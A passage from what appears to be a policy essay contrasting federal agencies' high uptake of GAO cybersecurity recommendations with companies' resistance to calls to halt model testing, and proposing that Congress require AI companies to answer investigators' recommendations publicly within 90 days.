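Other recommendations fare better. Brown testified that federal agencies had carried out about 84 percent of the more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations GAO had made since 2010. That is encouraging, but many of those recommendations were probably easier to accept than a demand that a company stop testing its best model. GAO's recommendations also go to agencies, which must justify their budgets to Congress.

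Congress could require AI companies, as well as agencies, to respond publicly to an investigator's recommendations within 90 days. A company could still reject a recommendation, but it would have to give reasons that legislators, courts and its own employees could check against the evidence.
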